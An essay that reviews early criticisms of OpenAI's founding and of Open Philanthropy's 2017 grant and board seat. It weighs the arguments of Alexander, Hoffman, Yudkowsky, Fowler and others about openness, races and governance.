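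This argument assumes that AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and is hard to control. Alexander agreed that sharing AI would make sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

He also doubted that openness would do much good. The founders may have feared that a company would use AI to overpower the government. He thought the government would notice and break up the company if its power grew slowly. If its power grew too fast for that, he argued, the world would be in a hard takeoff, when publishing is most dangerous. His claim that the government would step in looks weaker now that an American president has refused to slow the leading AI companies.

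Others raised different objections that month. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) compared open AI to open designs for nuclear bombs, and described a worry about killer AI that began only once OpenAI existed. In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor, argued that open algorithms were only a first step. The philosopher Patrick Lin came closest to identifying what later went wrong. He pointed out that removing the financial incentive doesn't necessarily stop things from going wrong, and asked who would define a good outcome for humanity. But he too seems to have assumed that the financial incentive was gone.

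The backers certainly knew about Alexander's essay. Someone sent it to Elon Musk in January 2016, and Open Philanthropy listed it as one of only three sources on its grant page, alongside two OpenAI documents. They were not careless to go ahead despite its objection, because they had part of an answer. Ilya Sutskever already planned for OpenAI to share less later, though in the email that Willison (2024) quotes, he still wanted to share everything in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

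Outsiders couldn't see that email until 2024, so in 2016 they debated the policy without knowing that its authors already meant to drop it. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety also disagreed about openness, and that many people feared concentrated power.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave the best reply to Alexander. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) predicted that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral would need a data centre as well as the downloaded plans. The most capable systems so far have needed computing on that scale, although cheaper computing weakens this protection over time.

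Alexander's main prediction remains untested, because OpenAI kept its most powerful models to itself and no hard takeoff has happened. His remarks about competition, which he added almost as an afterthought, held up better. He gathered from people in the field that teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone expected, so a careful developer might not be able to keep up while staying careful. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", and he hoped the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't.

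### Criticism that stayed private

Eliezer Yudkowsky now describes OpenAI's founding as a disaster. In a later interview excerpted by Quotewise, he calls it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thinks the founders worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

But his own institute welcomed OpenAI on the day of its launch. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that he was excited about the new lab and optimistic that it would produce good safety research. In November 2021 he struck that sentence out as misleading. He recalled feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, and said he had expressed only the optimism.

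A commenter on the 2021 forum post *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?* remembers that another critic, Gleb Tsipursky, wrote a long open letter against OpenAI in late 2015 and that Yudkowsky asked him not to publish it further. The commenter assumed that people were trying to fix things behind the scenes and that public hostility would get in their way. This account relies on one person's memory six years later, and the commenter could no longer find the letter.

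If these accounts are right, a funder who relied on public statements in 2016 would have seen much less opposition than there was. Open Philanthropy was better placed because it talked to safety organisations and other AI labs before making the grant. It may have heard harsher views from them, but it didn't publish what they said.

Yudkowsky wrote publicly in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by ruining a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, participants struggled to say what that cooperation had consisted of. One who agreed with Yudkowsky argued that two leading labs are harder to coordinate than one and that OpenAI's publications drew in more competitors, but admitted that other labs would probably have appeared anyway. A sceptic replied that humanity barely manages to cooperate on nuclear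 weapons and carbon emissions, and that AI is harder because it moves faster and costs less to develop.

The charge is too vague to judge as a claim about cooperation in general. The narrower point about two labs is sound, but in 2015 the backers could have heard it from Yudkowsky only in private.

Some people in that discussion still didn't want to hold it in public because they feared it would start a culture war and change nothing. Another participant had once kept quiet because they believed a "benevolent conspiracy" knew which conversations would help, but no longer believed one existed. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years also preferred to argue publicly, though the subject had made them anxious "countless times".

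### Benjamin Hoffman on the grant

In April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman divided his argument in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* into two cases, one where the work at OpenAI and DeepMind would lead towards superintelligence and one where it wouldn't.

If DeepMind would have used its comfortable lead to spend time on safety, OpenAI made a race more likely by taking that lead away. Each team would also trust its own caution more than its rival's, so even two careful teams could end up rushing.

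If the work would not lead to superintelligence, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would be a distraction, taking money, talent and Holden Karnofsky's time away from groups working directly on the safety of superintelligence.

Several readers disputed Hoffman's picture of a race between two labs, pointing out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind's victory at Go had done far more than OpenAI to provoke a race, because it humiliated players in countries where the game matters enormously. Hoffman admitted that he might have overrated DeepMind. The readers had the stronger argument in 2017, but ChatGPT's later effect on Google and Microsoft supports Hoffman.

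The second branch of Hoffman's argument failed because OpenAI's work turned out to be highly relevant to powerful AI, and Open Philanthropy was right to expect that it might be. On this question, Hoffman was closer to ordinary opinion in the field than the backers were. One of his readers wrote that saying you work on AGI "mostly just sounds silly and pretentious" to other researchers, though the same reader noted that Facebook's lab also said it was aiming for human-level intelligence. When OpenAI launched, Fortune (2015) called AI "a divisive issue in Nerdland". A funder who deferred to the sceptics would probably have skipped the grant in the mistaken belief that OpenAI didn't matter.

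Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting Open Philanthropy's public support as well as its $30 million. Some people thought that sum was cheap for a seat on the board of an organisation with $1 billion, but he reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else for the seat. He worried that people who later wanted to work on AI safety would take the grant as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded most of the other safety groups, so if they kept quiet about OpenAI, newcomers would assume that everyone agreed. Open Philanthropy had given one-sixtieth as much, $500,000, to his preferred recipient, MIRI, "despite our strong reservations" about its research.

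One reader pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion isn't cash, so $30 million might matter a lot to OpenAI. OpenAI's 2017 spending supports this guess. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. The grant paid $10 million a year, nearly a third of that. Hoffman replied that if the money mattered, the grant was enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the danger. So the backers had to defend the effect of either their money or their endorsement.

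Another reader objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need an endorsement. Some anecdotal evidence supports Hoffman. The commenter who remembered Tsipursky's letter first thought the grant was an April Fool's joke, then silently congratulated Open Philanthropy on a bold move, and felt even better after learning that Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI.

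Hoffman's posts came too late to stop the grant, but in time for the yearly reviews that Open Philanthropy had planned. Its staff also already knew that AI might provoke dangerous behaviour. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk by the officer in charge of its AI grants, treated the reactions of powerful groups to advanced AI as a main source of risk, alongside AI that doesn't do what people want.

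Doubts about the board seat itself came later. In 2021, after many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, the forum poster who wrote about "freaking out" asked whether readers were relying on Karnofsky's seat to hold everything together. Commenters worked out from OpenAI's website that he had already left the board and that Helen Toner had joined. One found this "pretty wild", because his seat had been central to the grant. Another saw nothing odd in Open Philanthropy buying a seat and later giving it to someone else it knew, though he was only guessing that it had chosen Toner. Two years later, the board failed to keep Sam Altman out, which showed that the doubt was justified.

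| Objection | Who raised it | Was it specific? | Could the backers have used it before the grant? | Has it proved right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing AI research lets the most careless developer win | Alexander, December 2015 | Yes | Yes | Untested, since OpenAI became less open |
| Competition is crowding out caution | Alexander, December 2015 | Partly | Yes | Largely |
| Open algorithms are not enough without shared data | Lawrence, December 2015 | Yes | Yes | Hard to say, since OpenAI later shared less of both |
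| OpenAI ruined cooperation on AI | Yudkowsky, in public by 2021 | No | Perhaps in private | Nobody can tell |
| OpenAI makes a race more likely | Hoffman, April 2017 | Yes | Not from him, but Alexander had described such a race | Largely |
| OpenAI is probably a distraction from superintelligence | Hoffman, April 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| The seat's real price is an endorsement | Hoffman, April 2017 | Yes | No | Plausibly |
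| One seat won't hold OpenAI to its mission | A forum post, 2021 | Fairly | No | Yes |

### Friends, advisers and silence

Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI went beyond his engagement to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Paul Christiano and her brother Dario, who were both working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy when it was about to fund the lab. It also said that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable labs "in large part" because of its technical advisers' views.

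That should have lowered Open Philanthropy's confidence. To illustrate by how much with made-up numbers, suppose a funder initially sees a 50% chance that a lab's leaders are trustworthy. If an independent reviewer would approve 80% of trustworthy leaders and 20% of untrustworthy ones, the reviewer's approval raises that chance to 80%. Advisers who work at the lab and like their colleagues might approve 95% of trustworthy leaders and 60% of untrustworthy ones, in which case their approval raises it only to about 61%.

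A friendly recommendation is still weak evidence in a lab's favour, and the conflict of interest is not evidence against the lab. Open Philanthropy's record with OpenAI fits this. It relied heavily on its advisers when it judged that the lab would be important, and it was right. Its belief that OpenAI's leaders shared its values held up much less well, though the same ties were present in both cases. Amodei and Christiano also knew more about OpenAI than any independent reviewer could have, so ignoring them would have been a mistake too.

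The appeal of taking part is harder to weigh. In a 2024 discussion of the grant, one participant thought that people who feared AI had long been drawn to the idea of building superintelligence well because it spared them from choosing between risking extinction and giving up hope of living to see a world of plenty. That may be true of some backers, but it wouldn't make their belief wrong.

The critics weren't impartial either. MIRI and its supporters wanted some of the same money. One of Hoffman's readers, a friend of someone closely involved in the grant, described how much it hurt to worry about AI before it was respectable and then see the funding go to more charming latecomers. She added that this pain had almost nothing to do with who was right. Hoffman had also once shared a house with Christiano.

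The agreements that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising the company can't explain Open Philanthropy's judgement in 2017, because people signed them on leaving. But because of these agreements, the later silence of former staff is weak evidence that they were satisfied. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote under *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?* that people with inside experience and a bad impression felt "both constrained and conflicted" about speaking publicly.

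When asked about such agreements in 2022, Karnofsky said that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. A critic later complained that he could have asked his contacts at the company. The complaint is reasonable, since Karnofsky had helped oversee OpenAI's governance until 2021. Someone in the same discussion guessed that Amodei and Christiano had signed such agreements, but nobody offered evidence.

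### Was the grant plainly bad in advance?

In May 2024, as OpenAI's safety leaders were resigning, Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that anyone should have seen the trouble coming. He reasoned that companies have rarely given up huge profits and power, so people should distrust altruistic promises that nobody can enforce and that would be very lucrative to break later. He therefore considered OpenAI's neglect of safety the default outcome. He wrote that those who made the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, had shown such poor judgement that independent people should re-examine their other major decisions.

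Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made the grant to gain influence at OpenAI, not to speed it up. He summarized the strong form of Fowler's claim as being that the grant was so obviously bad beforehand that people should think much less of everyone involved, and Fowler accepted the summary. Shlegeris thought such an argument could work in principle, but that Fowler hadn't come close to showing the grant was that obviously bad. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, prediction markets implied a good chance that he would stay out. If he had stayed out, Fowler would presumably have called the board's influence a success.

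Shlegeris is right that one bad result proves little. Suppose 80% of skilled grantmakers' long shots fail, compared with 95% of unskilled grantmakers'. If an observer thinks a grantmaker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, seeing one long shot fail should raise the probability of "unskilled" from 50% to only 54%. To justify a large loss of trust, Fowler needed to show that the reasoning was bad in 2017.

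The markets don't settle that question either. They show that, once the board had acted, informed outsiders thought it could win, but not how likely it seemed in 2017 that a board would find out what it needed to know and be willing to act. Fowler said the point moved him slightly, but he thought Open Philanthropy's close relationship with OpenAI gave it better information than an ordinary bettor had. His reply is weaker because Karnofsky was no longer a director in 2023.

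Fowler's argument about incentives is better than his verdict on the people. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant cover shared values, useful conversations and Karnofsky's weekly visits, but don't address what would hold OpenAI to its mission if billions of dollars were at stake. A funder could have asked that without inside information. The question was less pressing in March 2017 because OpenAI had no shareholders, but within four months its founders were planning a for-profit company.

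He was less careful about details. He accused Open Philanthropy of taking open-source AGI seriously as a route to safety, but when another participant quoted its words, he conceded that Open Philanthropy might have been politely downplaying the idea. Shlegeris's account of the grant was incomplete too. Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected the money itself to do some good.

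Another participant proposed settling whether OpenAI's failure was the default outcome by checking whether people said so at the time. Alexander and Hoffman had warned about races and openness, but neither made Fowler's argument that large profits would lead OpenAI to break its promises. The participant said that he was new to the subject in 2017 and would have instinctively disliked the grant, but would have kept quiet because he assumed more experienced people had subtle reasons he didn't know about.
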